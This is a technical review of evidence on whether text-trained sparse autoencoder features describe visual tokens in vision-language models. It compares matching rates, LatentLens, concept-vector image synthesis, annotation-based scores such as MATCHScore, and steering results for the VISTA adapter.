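$$r_i = W_{\text{in}}\, e_i, \qquad p_i = W_{\text{out}}\, \mathrm{norm}(d_i)$$

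$e_i$ is the direction the SAE's encoder uses to detect feature $i$, and $d_i$ is the feature's dictionary direction. The rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the model's vectors for input and output tokens, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before it predicts a token. A high score in $r_i$ means a token tends to activate the feature, and a high score in $p_i$ means the feature makes the model more likely to produce that token.

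Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and if the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". On average, 24% of the features in Gemma 2 2B pass this test on the output side. The share is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. The pattern is similar on the input side, partly because Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens.

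Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate vectors for input and output tokens, shows a different pattern. Many early features respond to particular input tokens, but almost none do after the first third of the network. Features that promote particular output tokens are nearly absent at first and make up more than half of the dictionary at the last layer. The exact shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern for output tokens hardly changed when they varied them.

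An early feature that recognises a word is of little use for describing a picture. In an example from Krojer and colleagues, a visual token from a photograph of a building lies close to the word "stories" in the phrase "building with many stories". At an early layer, the model has done little of the processing needed to establish from context that "stories" means floors rather than tales. A feature there might well be labelled as the word "story" and its variants, which a judge would reject for a photograph of a tower block. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) reports a similar contrast at the input of a vision-language model, where the nearest neighbours of text tokens are mostly variants of the same word, while visual tokens are already grouped by meaning.

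The usual scores for labels may miss this problem. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels in several ways, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a model uses the label to decide which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it uses the label to decide whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. They describe a feature at layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B whose label is specific about the tokens but vague about their context, so it scores well on fuzzing and badly on detection. The two scores usually agree more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But a picture provides context and no tokens, so a label that does well only on fuzzing may be useless for images.

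However, token-level features can't fully explain how the matching rate varies by layer, because Gemma 2 also has many of them in its late layers, where labels fit images best. For example, a late feature that promotes "freezer" and "ice" would give a good label for a photograph of a freezer. The matching rate probably depends on whether features respond to a word's form or to its meaning in context, but Liu and Deng's test does not separate the two.

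The text-only baseline does not fully solve the problem either, because features that only detect words can produce labels that fit a text. The baseline controls for how good the labels are, but not for whether they describe words or things.

VISTA provides better evidence that the early dictionaries are not the main obstacle. With the constraint, Kravets and colleagues got many more matches from the same SAEs and labels. If their rate of 0.63 is an average over the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B-it, the first 17 layers must average at least 0.43, even if every image matched at all nine later layers. Unless most of these early matches are due to chance, early labels can fit images when training moves the visual tokens into the right region.

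This also weakens the case for the word "fundamental", since VISTA changes only the adapter. Kravets and colleagues accordingly describe late alignment as a shortcoming of standard training. Training an adapter only to improve captions and answers doesn't push its output to resemble the text representations in early layers, as long as later layers can use that output.

### Comparing visual tokens with text from other layers

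Krojer and colleagues compared three ways of describing a visual token in words, none of which requires an SAE. Each compares the token's vector $x$ with a set of reference vectors and returns the words whose vectors score highest. The methods differ in where the reference vectors come from.

The embedding lens ranks each word $w$ by the cosine similarity between $x$ and $E_w$, the vector that represents $w$ at the input of the language model, before any layer has processed it. The logit lens uses the output vectors $U_w$ and ranks words by the product $x \cdot U_w$, as if the model had to predict a word from $x$ immediately. Each lens uses the same fixed set of vectors for every layer, so it works best where $x$ resembles those vectors.

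The logit lens usually works best near the end of the network. *READING IMAGES LIKE TEXTS* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied it at layer 25 of LLaVA-1.5-7B because meaningful words were clearest there.

LatentLens, a method from Krojer and colleagues, takes its references from text that the language model has already partly processed. The researchers ran 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions through each language model. They stored the vectors of individual words in context, with at most 20 examples per vocabulary token, at layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and at two layers near the end. For a visual token at any layer, they looked for the five vectors with the highest cosine similarity from any of the stored layers. A visual token at the input can therefore match a word as the model represents it at layer 8 or 16.

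They trained nine combinations of three language models and three image encoders, with both models frozen, and also tested six existing vision-language models. For the nine combinations, they sampled 100 patches from 100 images and had GPT-5 judge the words for each patch under the looser standard described earlier.

| Method | Reference vectors | Interpretable tokens, average | Pattern in the nine trained combinations |
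|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | output words | 24% | under 25% in early layers; 60–80% in late layers of OLMo |
| Embedding lens | input words | 32% | 34–62% for OLMo from the input on; 20–50% for LLaMA 3; under 20% for Qwen2 |
| LatentLens | words in context, from eight layers | 68% | mostly 60–85% at every layer |

The averages cover all 15 models, but LatentLens reached only 33% to 35% on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the two largest models after Molmo-72B. These results do not support the abstract's claim that most visual tokens are interpretable in every model. Both models have language models that were trained on images, so they are not close relatives of Venhoff and colleagues' model, but they do show that early interpretability is not universal.

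Visual tokens from early layers are often closest to text representations from much later layers. With OLMo and the image encoder SigLIP, most nearest neighbours of visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest neighbours of visual tokens from every layer came from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap. These layer numbers are approximate because the pool contains no text representations from between layers 8 and 16, but the jump is too large to be an effect of that gap.

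A plausible reason for the leap is that a visual token has already passed through a deep image encoder before it reaches the language model, while a word vector at the input has had no such processing. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the encoder's middle layers yield words for attributes such as "fur" and "yellow", while its later layers yield names of objects such as "bear". *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports a related pattern in vision and language models trained separately, with no adapter between them. When the researchers predicted language representations from visual ones, late vision layers worked best for late language layers, and early vision layers worked poorly for all of them.

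On this account, the low early matching rate and the high LatentLens score are compatible. The SAE for layer 1 was trained on layer 1's representations of text, so it may fail on a visual token that resembles text at layer 8. Venhoff and colleagues note that the middle and late layers seem to suit the image encoder's output better than the early ones do. The disagreement is then about what "aligned with language" means, since early visual tokens can differ from text at the same layer and still resemble text from deeper in the same model.

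Some evidence also suggests that visual tokens resemble the input words themselves. The embedding lens finds a fair number of fitting words in OLMo, and *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that visual tokens are partly aligned with the language model's input space. The Qwen2 results show that this resemblance depends heavily on the model.

The order in which alignment develops during training supports the same conclusion. Krojer and colleagues saved the adapter for OLMo and CLIP at several stages of training. After 100 of 12,000 steps, LatentLens rated only 12% of tokens interpretable. After 1,000 steps, it rated 67% interpretable at the input and layer 1, but only 17% at deeper layers. By step 6,000, the rate was about 75% at all layers. In this model, resemblance to text therefore appeared first at the input, although the matching-rate profile might lead a reader to expect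 it first in late layers.

### Length and offset

An SAE can also fail on a token whose vector points in a suitable direction, because the SAE's activations depend on the vector's length. In the toy example from the background section, the vector $(3, 4)$ activated one of three features, and the reconstruction error was 4% of the vector's squared length. The vector $(30, 40)$ points in the same direction, but the encoder computes $30 - 5 = 25$, $40 - 5 = 35$ and $18 + 32 - 1 = 49$, so all three features activate. The reconstruction is $(54.4, 74.2)$, and the error is 71% of the squared length.

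Both matching-rate studies found high error and many active features for visual tokens in early layers. Krojer and colleagues report that the vectors for visual tokens were longer than those for text tokens in all nine of their trained combinations, often by a factor of 10 to 100. They did not study Gemma, but in LLaMA 3 they found some visual tokens with lengths above 100,000. This might help explain why visual tokens in a LLaMA model never converged with text in Kravets and colleagues' unconstrained experiments. A layer rescales a vector before processing it, so what the layer adds does not grow with the vector's length. Later layers can therefore hardly change the direction of a visual token that starts out extremely long. No one has tested this explanation for the SAE results.

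Visual tokens may also share a large component that text tokens lack. Suppose text vectors for animals have the form $(2, y)$ and visual tokens have the form $(-8, y)$, with $y = 1$ for dogs and $y = -1$ for cats. The cosine similarity between a dog patch, $(-8, 1)$, and the text vector for "dog", $(2, 1)$, is −0.83, so they point in roughly opposite directions. An SAE trained on the text vectors would probably reconstruct the patch badly. But if researchers subtract the average text vector, $(2, 0)$, from the vector for "dog" and the average visual token, $(-8, 0)$, from the patch, both become $(0, 1)$.

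A method that only ranks neighbours can succeed without this subtraction. The dog patch has a similarity of −0.83 with "dog" and −0.94 with "cat", so "dog" is still nearer. LatentLens always returns five neighbours, however far away they are. At layer 16 in Krojer and colleagues' models, the similarity with the nearest neighbour was often between 0.15 and 0.4. At a similarity of 0.2, the neighbour's direction accounts for only 4% of the token's squared length. LatentLens therefore shows that the closest texts tend to fit the picture, which is weaker than showing that visual tokens are close to text.

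### Images made from concept vectors

Wybitul and colleagues take the model's representation of a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer and search for an image with a similar representation at the same layer. If another model recognises Jupiter in that image, the representations of the word and the image must have something in common. Unlike LatentLens, this method never compares a visual token from an early layer with text from a late one, so the Mid-Layer Leap cannot explain a positive result.

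To obtain the concept vector for a word $w$ at layer $l$, the researchers recorded the vector at the word's own position and subtracted the average over 100 unrelated words:

$$c_l(w) = x_l(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{u \in B} x_l(u)$$

where $B$ is the set of unrelated words. They treated images similarly. From each visual token they subtracted the average visual token of a plain grey image, and then they combined the patches into one vector, giving more weight to patches that resembled the concept and to patches near the centre.

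The search started from a grey image and adjusted it over 600 steps to raise the cosine similarity between the image's vector and $c_l(w)$. A search over pixels can easily find meaningless patterns that exploit quirks of a model, so to discourage this the researchers built the image as a sum of coarse and fine components, shifted it at random and added noise. GPT-5 then named the subject of each image, with or without a hint such as "What animal is in the image?", and a smaller model graded the answers.

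One experiment covered about 100 concepts at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. With hints, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animal images made from layer 1, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. It failed to recognise famous people and nationalities at almost every layer. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals.

These percentages are based on few concepts. With ten animals, a rate of 50% would have a standard error of 16 points even if each animal counted as a single yes or no. The paper also gives a range of 40% to 50% for animals over the early layers, which does not quite fit with more than half at layer 1. There were four seasons, so a model told to name a season would be right a quarter of the time by guessing. Some of the images contain the written word instead of a picture of the thing. Such an image shows that the model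 connects printed letters with a word, but not that it connects a photograph of a lion with "lion". The researchers did not count these cases.

The results by layer are almost the reverse of the matching-rate profile. Recognition was best in the early layers, dropped sharply at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly afterwards. Wybitul and colleagues point out that a recognisable image is evidence of alignment, but a failed search may only mean that the search did not work. The drop therefore does not show that Gemma 3 loses the connection between words and images in its middle layers. When they repeated the animal test on another model, InternVL 3 8B, recognition stayed high in the middle layers.

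A successful search shows that some image has a representation like the word's, but ordinary photographs might have quite different ones. Wybitul and colleagues partly address this by testing 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, the vector for "apple" was more similar to the apple photographs than to the orange ones, and the reverse held for "orange". Around layers 15 to 22, the vectors for both words were more similar to random noise than to photographs of either fruit. The early-layer result is evidence from natural images, but telling two fruits apart is much easier than picking three fitting labels out of thousands.

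### Ratings and interventions in LLaVA-NeXT

*Line of Sight* examined features directly and found more agreement between text and images in later layers. It trained SAEs on a mixture of text and image tokens from LLaVA-NeXT 7B, at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. For each sampled feature, a human rater saw examples of the text and the image patches that activated it and described the two sets separately. If the descriptions agreed, the feature counted as multimodal. The share of multimodal features grew with depth, and so did the share of multimodal neurons, the individual units of the network.

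The result for neurons is useful because it cannot come from differences between SAE training runs. It supports Venhoff and colleagues' claim that images and text share more of their representation in later layers. But the ratings begin at layer 8, a quarter of the way through the model, so they leave out the earlier layers, which are the most disputed. The dictionaries also contain features learned from images, so the ratings don't show how well a text-only dictionary would have done.

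Other experiments in the same study distinguish whether visual tokens contain information from how they represent it. A linear classifier could identify the object in a picture from the average visual token at layers throughout the model. The researchers could also make the model describe a different object by adding the difference between the average tokens for pictures of the two objects to every visual token. A vector built from the words for the two objects worked no better than a random vector.

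This is hard to reconcile with early alignment in the strong sense. Subtracting one word's vector from another's removes any component that all words share, so a constant offset between text and images cannot explain the failure. Yet Wybitul and colleagues found that text vectors with the average removed could guide the construction of recognisable images. LLaVA-NeXT may be less aligned than Gemma 3. It is also possible that a text direction correlates with the right images but the model does not use it to describe them.

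The study also suggests that the model may finish using the visual tokens quite early. When the researchers set all visual tokens to zero at an early layer, the descriptions became incoherent, but doing so after layer 12 of 32 had little effect. If Gemma 2 works similarly, it could finish using the visual tokens before their labels fit well at layer 18. The evidence is weak because the score measured whether a description was coherent, not whether it was true, and a model can write a coherent description without information from the image.

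### Which objections survive

None of the contrary studies used Gemma 2. This is a serious limitation when comparing the results of Wybitul and colleagues, who studied Gemma 3. That model was trained to predict text with visual tokens in its input, so its language model could adapt to images, while Gemma-2-2b-it stayed frozen. Early alignment in Gemma 3 may therefore result from joint training.

The same objection applies less to Krojer and colleagues, who froze the language model in their nine trained combinations. Their adapter was a small three-layer network, while Venhoff and colleagues used a linear map. But when Krojer and colleagues tried a linear map with OLMo and CLIP, the share of interpretable tokens changed by only 0.2 points. Training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5 points. Neither the more complex adapter nor the longer captions can explain the high early scores,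 at least in that model.

Differences in measurement matter more. GPT-5 judged single patches for LatentLens, while GPT-4o judged whole images for the matching rate and applied a stricter standard. Krojer and colleagues also do not report testing an SAE on their visual tokens, so it is unknown how many of the tokens that LatentLens described well would have activated a fitting text feature.

Wybitul and colleagues describe Venhoff and colleagues' evidence as indirect, based on reconstruction error and sparsity. They leave out the matching rate, which compares labels with pictures and is the most direct evidence of the three.

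The original inference is therefore too strong. A low early rate still shows that, after ordinary training, an early layer's text SAE rarely has a feature that fits the visual tokens at that layer. But those tokens may carry content in a form the language model uses for text elsewhere. The contrary evidence does not establish that early visual tokens look like early text, and the failed interventions in LLaVA-NeXT count against assuming so.

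### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test the competing explanations on one model with one set of images. CLIP combined with Gemma-2-2b-it is the natural choice because Venhoff and colleagues have released its trained weights and code. Researchers would save the visual tokens for 1,000 photographs at six layers, such as 1, 4, 8, 13, 18 and 24, and interpret each layer's tokens with all six layers' dictionaries, giving 36 combinations. The six with matching layers reproduce the usual measurement, and the other 30 show whether early visual tokens are easier to interpret with a later layer's dictionary.

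LatentLens could be tested on the same grid, with its references restricted to one layer at a time. To make its output comparable, the model that writes the SAE labels would also write a short label from the nearest passages. One judge would see three labels and the whole image in every case, without knowing which method or layer produced the labels. People would check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

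A written caption of each photograph would provide the text-only baseline. The judge would compare the caption's labels with the same photograph, and both methods would use the same number of tokens from the caption and the image. The captions would have to stay out of the LatentLens pool, or each caption's nearest neighbour would be itself. Every point of the grid needs this baseline because a layer 8 dictionary may work badly on any layer 1 vector, including those from ordinary text. With a shuffled-image control for each measurement, the full design requires $2 \times 36 \times 1000 \times 2 \times 2 = 288{,}000$ verdicts.

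The researchers should also repeat the SAE measurements after two adjustments to the visual tokens, neither of which requires training. One would rescale the tokens to the typical length of text tokens at that layer, and the other would replace their average with the average text vector.

| Result for visual tokens from layer 1, after correction for chance | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Low with the layer 1 dictionary, high with the layer 8 dictionary | The tokens express the image in a form that text takes later |
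| Low at first, high after rescaling or changing the average | Length or offset kept the SAE from finding the content |
| Low with every dictionary, high with LatentLens | The nearest texts fit, but the text features do not capture the resemblance |
| Low with every method, while captions score high | Early visual tokens are misaligned with language, as Venhoff and colleagues concluded |

Lieberum and colleagues also released SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Researchers could use this larger model to measure how much it matters that the SAEs for Gemma-2-2b-it were trained on the base version.

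A second run on Gemma 3 4B would connect the results with those of Wybitul and colleagues. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for the whole Gemma 3 family, and Wybitul and colleagues note that their method accepts concept vectors from any source, including SAEs. Researchers could take an early feature labelled "dogs", synthesise an image from its direction and check whether photographs of dogs activate the same feature. If the synthetic image is recognisable but the photographs do not activate the feature, alignment with the concept is possible at that layer but not typical of natural images.

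## What the rate says about a dictionary

The matching rate is ambiguous evidence about the visual tokens when it is low in an early layer, and about the SAE when it is high. Kravets and colleagues use it as their interpretability score, but it is an average over images, and the judge may never evaluate most of the dictionary's features. A rate of 0.63 therefore doesn't mean that 63% of the features have good labels.

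### Scoring images and scoring features

Suppose a dictionary has 16,000 features, and 100 of them respond to common things such as people, dogs, cars and sky, and have accurate labels. If the three strongest features on every test image are among these 100, and at least one of their labels fits the image, the matching rate is 100%, even if the other 15,900 labels are nonsense.

In the reverse case, 15,900 features have accurate labels, but the three strongest features on every image come from another hundred, which respond to lighting and contrast but have labels about legal terms. The matching rate is zero, although more than 99% of the labels are accurate. The frequency filter that Venhoff and colleagues apply might not remove these hundred features. Each one reaches the top three on only 3% of the images on average, so if it is inactive on the rest, it stays below the filter's 5% limit.

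The two kinds of score average over different things:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \in T_i} v_{ij}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} s_j$$

The matching rate $R$ counts a feature only on the images where it reaches the top three, while the feature-level score $F$ counts all $D$ features in the dictionary equally. In $R$, $T_i$ is the set of top three features for image $i$, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the label of feature $j$ fits that image and 0 otherwise. In $F$, $s_j$ is the quality of feature $j$ as measured by some test.

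Each of the 1,000 images supplies three features at each layer, so at most 3,000 of the 16,384 features, or 18%, can reach the judge. The number is lower if the same feature is selected for several images. Kravets and colleagues do not report how many different features the images supplied.

The matching rate also depends on the labels, adapter and images, so two groups could report very different rates for the same dictionary. For DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B-it, the SAE constraint roughly tripled the rate without changing any features or labels. A score computed only from the SAE, its labels and text would not have changed.

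Researchers could get a feature-level score from the same set-up by asking the judge about each label separately, then averaging the verdicts for each feature before averaging across features. If the 3,000 places were split among a hundred features, each would get about 30 verdicts, enough for a rough estimate. With 3,000 features, each would get only one verdict, which is weak evidence about that feature.

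### What a match leaves out

The judge receives only three labels, although each of VISTA's 256 visual tokens activated about 69 features on average on the DomainNet pictures. In the earlier beach example, the feature for sports equipment was active on the frisbee but ranked fourth after filtering, so its label had no effect on the result. A dictionary whose strong activations are accurate and whose weaker ones are mostly noise would score as well as one in which both are accurate.

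The matching rate also doesn't count mistaken activations that fall below the top three. Suppose a dog feature is in the top three on 40 images, all of which show dogs, and is weakly active below the top three on 400 images without dogs. It would be judged a match all 40 times, but someone who took any activation as a sign of a dog would be wrong on 400 of the 440 images.

The opposite error, content without a feature, is just as hard to detect. If the dictionary had no feature for frisbees, the beach photograph would still match on the dog. The judge decides only whether a given label fits the picture, not whether the labels leave anything out. A street scene with eight kinds of object counts as a full success if the labels name one of them.

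Finally, an SAE leaves part of each vector unexplained. The language model works with the whole visual token $x$, but the features account only for the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The reconstruction error gives the size of the difference but does not show whether the missing part matters to the model. Karvonen and colleagues measure this for text with a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

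$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H^*$ is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. The same test would work for captions. If the loss on captions were 2.0 with the original visual tokens, 5.0 with zeros and 2.6 with reconstructions, the score would be $(2.6 - 5.0)/(2.0 - 5.0) = 0.8$, meaning that the features preserve 80% of what the visual tokens contribute to the captions. A dictionary with a matching rate of 0.63 could score much higher or lower than this.

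A dictionary could score high on both measures and still reveal nothing about the parts from which the model builds its representations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited size could reconstruct every vector perfectly using one active feature per vector, by having a separate feature for each. If each feature's label described its own input, every image would match, but the dictionary would be just a list of inputs.

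### The automated interpretability score

The most common feature-level measure for text SAEs is the automated interpretability score. Karvonen and colleagues compute it for 1,000 features per SAE, drawn from those that activate at least once. They run 2 million tokens through the model, and GPT-4o-mini then describes each feature based on passages that activate it, with the activating tokens marked.

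The model then receives the description and 14 new passages without marks: two on which the feature is most active, two sampled with a probability that rises with the activation, and ten chosen at random. It has to say which of them activate the feature. The score for feature $j$ is the share it gets right:

$$s_j = \frac{1}{14}\sum_{m=1}^{14} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Here $y_m$ is 1 if the feature is active somewhere in passage $m$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat{y}_m$ is the prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when the two agree. The SAE's score is the average over its sampled features. Because the researchers sample features instead of taking the most active ones, this average estimates the score for the whole dictionary, excluding features that never activate.

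If none of the random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "none" gets ten of 14 right and scores 0.71, so a useful description has to score between 0.71 and 1. A description that fits the two strongest passages but is too narrow for the two weaker ones scores 12/14, or 0.86.

A broad label scores badly on this test. Suppose it fits all four activating passages and six of the ten random ones. The judge then gets 8 of 14 right, a score of 0.57, which is worse than always answering "none". The same label would tend to raise the matching rate, because it would fit many pictures. This is the clearest case in which the two scores would move in opposite directions.

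They could also differ because one uses text and the other images. A feature that activates only on the word "story" can score very well without providing a useful label for a photograph.

The SAEBench procedure also generates its own feature descriptions, so a good score does not validate the Neuronpedia labels that Kravets and colleagues gave their judge. The procedure does have some support, since Paulo and colleagues found that language models' judgements correlate with human ones in this kind of test.

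Karvonen and colleagues found that the score generally rose as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, but that it distinguished poorly between types of SAE. Other measures got worse with size. Feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific one covers, increased for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a series of nested dictionaries. The features in a larger dictionary can therefore be easier to describe individually, while those for general concepts miss more cases. The study covers only one layer of each of the two models for which the researchers trained SAEs, so it can't show whether the score changes across layers in the same way as the matching rate.

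### Matching features to human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares features with what people had already marked in photographs, without using feature labels or language-model judges. The photographs came from COCO, which covers 80 kinds of object, and CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes such as bill shape and breast pattern. The SAEs had 128 to 4,096 features and encoded one vector per image from CLIP or DINOv2, with no language model involved.

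For each concept, the researchers listed the images that show it and the images on which a feature has any activation above zero. Precision is the share of the feature's images that show the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's images on which the feature is active. The $F_\beta$ score combines them:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

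Precision and recall count equally in $F_\beta$ when $\beta = 1$, and precision counts more when $\beta = 0.5$. One-to-one matching assigns each concept the feature with the highest $F_1$.

Many-to-one matching allows for concepts that the SAE has split among several features. The method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, picks the feature that best fits the concept and sets aside the concept's images on which that feature is active. It then repeats this with the remaining images, adding one feature to the group each time. The group counts as active if any of its features is active. The search stops when adding another feature no longer improves the group's $F_1$, or when the group reaches its maximum size, which is three in the main experiments.

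Suppose that in a set of ten images, images 1 to 6 show dogs. Feature A is active on images 1 to 4, feature B on 5 and 6, and feature C on 1 to 8. One-to-one matching selects C, which has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.86. With $F_{0.5}$ as the selection rule, the many-to-one method starts with A, because A scores 0.91 and C scores 0.79. It then adds B. A and B together cover exactly the dog images, so their combined $F_1$ is 1.

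The overall result, MATCHScore, is the average $F_1$ over all concepts:

$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a, \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z_l\Big)$$

where $y_a$ records which images show concept $a$, $S_a$ is the group of features matched to it, and $z_l$ records where feature $l$ is active. The symbol $\bigvee$ means "or". The formula printed in the paper has "and" instead, but the algorithm combines features with "or".

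Larger dictionaries offer more chances of a lucky match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. A shuffled-image control would serve the same purpose for the matching rate. The raw score fell clearly when they replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, but two older measures of how consistent a feature's images are did not reliably fall. Heap and colleagues found a similar weakness in automated interpretability scores on random transformers.

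Many-to-one matching consistently scored higher than one-to-one matching. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 features on COCO, groups of up to ten features chosen by careful search scored 0.40 above the untrained baseline, while taking the ten features with the highest individual scores gave only 0.16. All the SAEs scored well below classifiers trained directly on the CLIP vectors, so the vectors contained information about the concepts that no small group of features captured.

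To check whether matched features follow the concept itself, the researchers used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. They produced 2,933 pairs of birds with one changed attribute and 2,534 COCO scenes with one kind of object removed. Their second score, TAPAScore, is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the matched group when the edit adds the concept and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the change when the edit removes it. If the features for umbrellas are active on 80 of 100 pictures before the umbrellas disappear and on 20 afterwards, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.6. The COCO edits only remove objects, so the score is 0.6.

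The two scores did not always agree. For one type of SAE on CLIP's bird vectors, MATCHScore rose as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. The correlation between the scores was positive on the bird images, but across the COCO configurations it was near zero for many-to-one matching and negative for one-to-one matching. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but TAPAScore fell less sharply with DINOv2, which suggests that the best size depends on the encoder.

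A match can mislead. For example, the feature matched to "sports ball" was most active on four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball. A matching-rate judge who saw the label "tennis" would rightly accept all four. The edited pairs are a harder test because they check whether the feature switches off when the ball is removed and the tennis court remains. This test still has some noise, since features matched to attributes that the edit should have left alone changed state about 21% of the time on the bird pairs and 12% on the COCO pairs. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low.

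MATCHScore is an average over concepts, so it is not strictly a score over features either. With 80 concepts and at most three features for each, no more than 240 features can contribute, and the rest of the dictionary can be useless without lowering the score. It also covers only annotated concepts, so on COCO a good feature for frisbees counts but one for beaches does not, because COCO has no beach category. Unlike the matching rate, MATCHScore counts missed images and false activations across the whole collection.

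If researchers applied all three measures to one vision-language model, they could expect disagreements such as these:

| Situation | Matching rate | Automated interpretability score | Concept matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred good features always rank highest, and the other labels are wrong | High | Low | Depends on which concepts the hundred cover |
| The top features have labels that fit almost any picture | High | Low for those features | Ignores labels |
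| Separate features for many breeds share the work of "dog" | High | High | Low one to one, higher many to one |
| A dog feature is also weakly active on many other pictures | High | Can still be high | Low precision |
| The adapter's visual tokens do not resemble text | Low | Unchanged | Probably low |

The third measure would be fairly easy to add to VISTA's evaluation, because Kravets and colleagues already use COCO images. They could count a feature as active on an image if any visual token activates it, then compare the images where it is active with the object annotations, at every layer. They would need an activation threshold above zero, because with 256 tokens per image, stray activations would otherwise make precision very low.

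### Whether matching features control the output

A feature can have a fitting label without affecting what the model does. Kravets and colleagues therefore tested whether they could change the model's description of an object by editing the visual tokens that cover it. They took 100 COCO photographs in which the target object fills between 2% and 30% of the picture and used the object's bounding box to select the patches. To remove a concept, they subtracted its SAE direction from those tokens, and to replace the object they added the direction of another concept:

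$$v' = v - \beta\, d_{\text{remove}}, \qquad v' = v + \alpha\, d_{\text{add}}$$

Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were 10. These changes were made in the first three layers of the Gemma models and the first two of LLaMA.

A language model then scored each new description from 0 to 2. A removal scored 0 if the description still mentioned the object, and a replacement scored 0 if the new concept was missing or the old one remained. A successful edit scored 2 if every new detail was in the picture and 1 if some were invented. In one example, removing "cat" from a picture of a cat on a couch produced a description of a person on the couch, in a white shirt and a red scarf. Kravets and colleagues explain that subtraction leaves a gap, which the language model fills with something plausible.

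The average scores without and with the SAE constraint were as follows:

| Encoder | Language model | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.22 → 1.43 | 0.06 → 1.46 |
| DINOv2 | Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.22 → 1.46 | 0.04 → 1.49 |
| DINOv2 | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 1.29 | 0.02 → 1.56 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.49 → 0.81 |
| I-JEPA | Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.13 → 0.91 |
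| I-JEPA | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.10 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 1.08 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-2B-it | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.38 → 0.18 |
| CLIP | Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.03 → 0.62 |
| CLIP | LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.02 → 0.18 |

The improvement with DINOv2 is far too large to be noise. With Gemma-2-2B-it, the number of successful removals rose from 12 to 96 out of 100, though 49 of the 96 came with invented details.

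Kravets and colleagues also compare VISTA with two earlier methods that train SAEs on CLIP itself, and report gains of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over the better of the two. For removal, VISTA's advantage is that it disturbs the rest of the scene less. The stronger competitor removed the object in 95 cases, almost as many as VISTA, but 84 of its descriptions contained invented details. For replacement, VISTA also succeeds more often, in 87 cases against 65.

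With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B-it, both averages fell. The drop for removal, 0.06, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.10 if the two sets of scores are independent. The drop for replacement, 0.20, has a standard error of about 0.09, so it is probably real, but the evidence is modest. The safest conclusion is that the constraint did not make CLIP's tokens easier to steer in this model.

Kravets and colleagues claim that labels transfer with every encoder, which implies that the constraint also raised CLIP's matching rate in this model, although they publish that rate only as a curve. If the rate did rise, the labels fit more images while control of the output stayed the same or got worse. A higher matching rate would then not be enough to predict better steering.

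The likely reason is that CLIP's matching features often activate outside the object's box (its spatial localization accuracy is 0.201), while the steering test edits only the patches inside it. The matching rate ignores position. When Kravets and colleagues applied a CLIP edit to every token, it could change the description, but the model also described people and fences that weren't in the image. So the text directions have some effect on CLIP's tokens, but the effect is hard to confine to one object.

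Localization accuracy is a much better guide to these results. The nine constrained combinations form 36 pairs. The combination with the higher localization accuracy also has the higher removal score in 33 of them and the higher replacement score in 32. This is weaker evidence than 36 independent comparisons would be, because there are only three encoders and they differ in other ways too. Still, anyone who wants to edit single objects should look at localization accuracy before the matching rate.

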